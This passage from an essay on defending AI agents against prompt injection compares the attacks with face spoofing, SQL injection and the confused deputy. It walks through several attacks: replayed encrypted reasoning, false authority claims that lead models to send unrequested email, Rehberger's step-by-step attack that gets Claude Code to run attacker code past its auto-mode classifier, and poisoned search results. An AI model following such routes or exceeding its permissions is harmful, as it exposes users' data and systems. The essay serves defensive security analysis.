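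Encryption doesn't fully solve this either. Researchers showed in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were giving customers encrypted blocks of a model's reasoning that anyone could replay in another session or with a different model. An attacker could get one model to reason about sending out private data and feed that reasoning to another model, which was much more likely to follow it than to follow ordinary text. A valid block showed that one of the provider's models had produced the reasoning, but not which model or when. The researchers could no longer carry out the attacks after reporting them.

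Most of these gaps result from how developers built the software, so better software could close many of them. A word processor could store the origin of each paragraph, whereas redesigning a face matcher cannot recover what the camera never recorded. But developers have done little of this work. Narisetty and colleagues write that every labelling scheme relies on sources being assigned correctly, and they found this assignment under-specified in every system they surveyed.

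### Presence and authority

A face-recognition lock uses a liveness check to confirm that a living person is at the camera, and a matcher to identify them. Little remains to decide after that, because someone has already decided that this person may come in. But an agent still has to work out what its owner has authorised, even when the owner is present and genuine.

Suppose a stranger phones the owner, poses as the accountant and gives a new account number for a supplier. The owner then types an order to change the supplier's details. This is a real instruction because the owner issued it and was entitled to. The stranger has deceived a person, so there is no prompt injection to detect. If the owner instead pastes in an email in which the stranger orders the change, that order is only depicted, even though the proof that the owner was present is just as good.

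Face recognition has this gap too. A fraudster can talk a bank customer into looking at the camera and approving a transfer, and the customer will pass every liveness check. Liveness checks were never meant to prove good judgement, so the objection is partly misplaced. The gap matters more for agents because an assistant may have dozens of tools, while a face-recognition lock can only open.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that models that resist ordinary injections can still misjudge authority. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a tool for sending email, but the user had asked only for a summary. The model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the incoming email claimed prior authorisation and in 49.8% when it made an ordinary request. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injections did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of authority made little difference, and the models mostly failed to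 detect that the user had not asked them to write to anyone. Yet neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest.

The system prompt in the first test allowed actions that the user had authorised or that a verifiable policy supported. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have conflicted with these conditional permissions, which would make 88.2% a poor estimate for other set-ups.

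A person who is present may not judge much better. Willison reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers approved or refused actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, although all of them were at the keyboard when it appeared. They might have taken more care with their own computers and data.

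### The price of an attempt

An attacker who uses silicone masks needs an expensive new one for each victim. A false instruction costs almost nothing to write, reword or send, and the same text may work on everyone who uses the same model. The number of possible variants has no practical limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

different texts of 50 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but a filter that blocks known phrases can't keep up with the rest.

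Low cost also changes what counts as a good defence. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from public datasets, many of them entries in two contests. Only about 2% of the distinct contest entries achieved their goal. Somebody sending emails can afford about 49 failures for each success, which a mask-maker could hardly do.

The defender may even pay more than the attackers. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and try to extract a secret. Willison recounts that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts. None succeeded, but processing them cost Irarrázaval $500, about eight cents per attempt. Google also suspended the account because it received so much mail.

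The best reply to this objection is that attempts that take little effort are often bad, and the same contest supports it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules about email, and thousands of attempts failed. The hard part of an attack is finding a technique that works. Willison adds that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. Logging works less well if attackers can buy the same product and practise on their own copy. False faces are getting cheaper too, with printed nylon masks sold online and face-swap programs that run on a home computer.

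### Attacks that contain no instruction

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, who had earlier planted false memories in Gemini, published an attack on Claude Code under the name wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier that judges each action. The user in Rehberger's test asked only for a summary of a website, and the agent ended up running the attacker's code on the user's computer. It happened in stages:

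1. The website returned an error to the agent's usual tool for reading pages, so the agent switched to a more powerful one.
2. That tool downloaded an archive of records in an unusual format, together with a program for reading them.
3. The agent refused to run the unfamiliar program and wrote its own.
4. It ran its own program inside the downloaded folder, where the programming language picked up one of the attacker's files in place of a standard component.

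Rehberger had planned for the refusal in the third step. An attack of this kind makes the harmful route look like the sensible way to finish the user's task. He wrote that it "does not tell the model what to do".

Rehberger tried three variants of the attack five times each, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gives success rates of 60% to 80%, or three to four runs out of five. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the attack works. In a test Anthropic had commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the same model in auto mode. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

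Willison first discussed the attack as a prompt injection. A reader then pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed, calling it "more of a confused environment attack". A perfect detector of depicted instructions would have found nothing. The nearest equivalent in face recognition would be swapping the signs on two doors, so that an employee with a genuine face unlocks the wrong one.

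An attack can be more effective when it avoids explicit commands. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify hostile agents, used a decoy server to try to get each agent to reveal the name of its model. In one version, the name was a required field in the server's protocol, and agents gave it in 14 of 15 runs. In the other, an injected command explicitly asked for the name, and agents gave the true one in none of 30 runs. They recognised the command as a prompt injection, and some then worked out that the server was a trap. The test was small, and a required field is still a kind of request, though it isn't addressed to the model.

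False information can also do the harm. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five agents judge whether claims were true, using search results that the researchers had partly replaced with falsehoods. When the agents reached a verdict, it was wrong 7.9% of the time with clean results, 40.2% with one false passage in ten, and 55.8% with three in ten. Falsehoods written in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often than those written as formal academic prose or rumour, so a filter that looked for pushy language would miss the most effective kind.

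The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Zhan and colleagues also built traps out of fake papers that cite each other in circles, which can use up an agent's time without making it believe anything false. They conclude that resistance to falsehoods is a poor predictor of resistance to these traps. Their figures only weakly support this, because among the four models that used the tools enough to test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks and Qwen2.5-72B did worst against both.

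Sometimes no single piece of text is false or suspicious. *Trust No Tool* (2026) tests agents with tools that behave almost normally until the final call contains a particular combination of details. A detector that reads only the prompt and the tools' descriptions may miss the danger, because the danger comes from that combination.

These attacks are strong evidence against copying face detectors, but much weaker evidence against limiting what a successful attack can do. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords to steal. An integrity rule could also have labelled the whole downloaded folder as untrusted and blocked the agent from running any program in it. Neither measure helps if a person acts on an agent's false conclusion.

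### SQL injection and the confused deputy

SQL injection, an older problem in software security, is a better comparison than faces for explaining why filters keep failing. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with other flaws in which data and commands share a channel. Programmers prevented SQL injection by separating the two, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. Designs such as CaMeL apply the same separation by setting the agent's plan before any model reads an email.

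David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous if it leads people to expect the same fix to work, because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish between them. People also never want a database to run a customer's surname as code, but they often want an assistant to do what an email asks.

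David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. The term comes from an incident that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let its compiler write to a system folder so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler had permission to write there, although the user didn't, so it overwrote the file and the billing data was lost.

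As Hardy explains it, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. Knowing the billing file's name would then be useless to a user who had no capability for it.

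This comparison accounts for authority much better than the one with faces. The stranger can't send mail from the owner's account, but the assistant can, and the stranger uses text to direct it. The comparison also fits Rehberger's attack, which needed no false instruction. The agent had the user's permission to run programs, and the attacker controlled the folder where it ran them.

Hardy's compiler is an imperfect match for a language model. It did exactly what its code specified, and capabilities can fix a program like that. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because a model that chooses which authority to use may still choose wrongly, even with capabilities. He therefore recommends limiting what the model can do, for instance by cutting its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

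Neither comparison explains why the wording of an attack matters so much. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file however the user had phrased the request, but the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested mostly failed once they changed its style. A mask that resembles somebody is still the better model for this sensitivity to wording.
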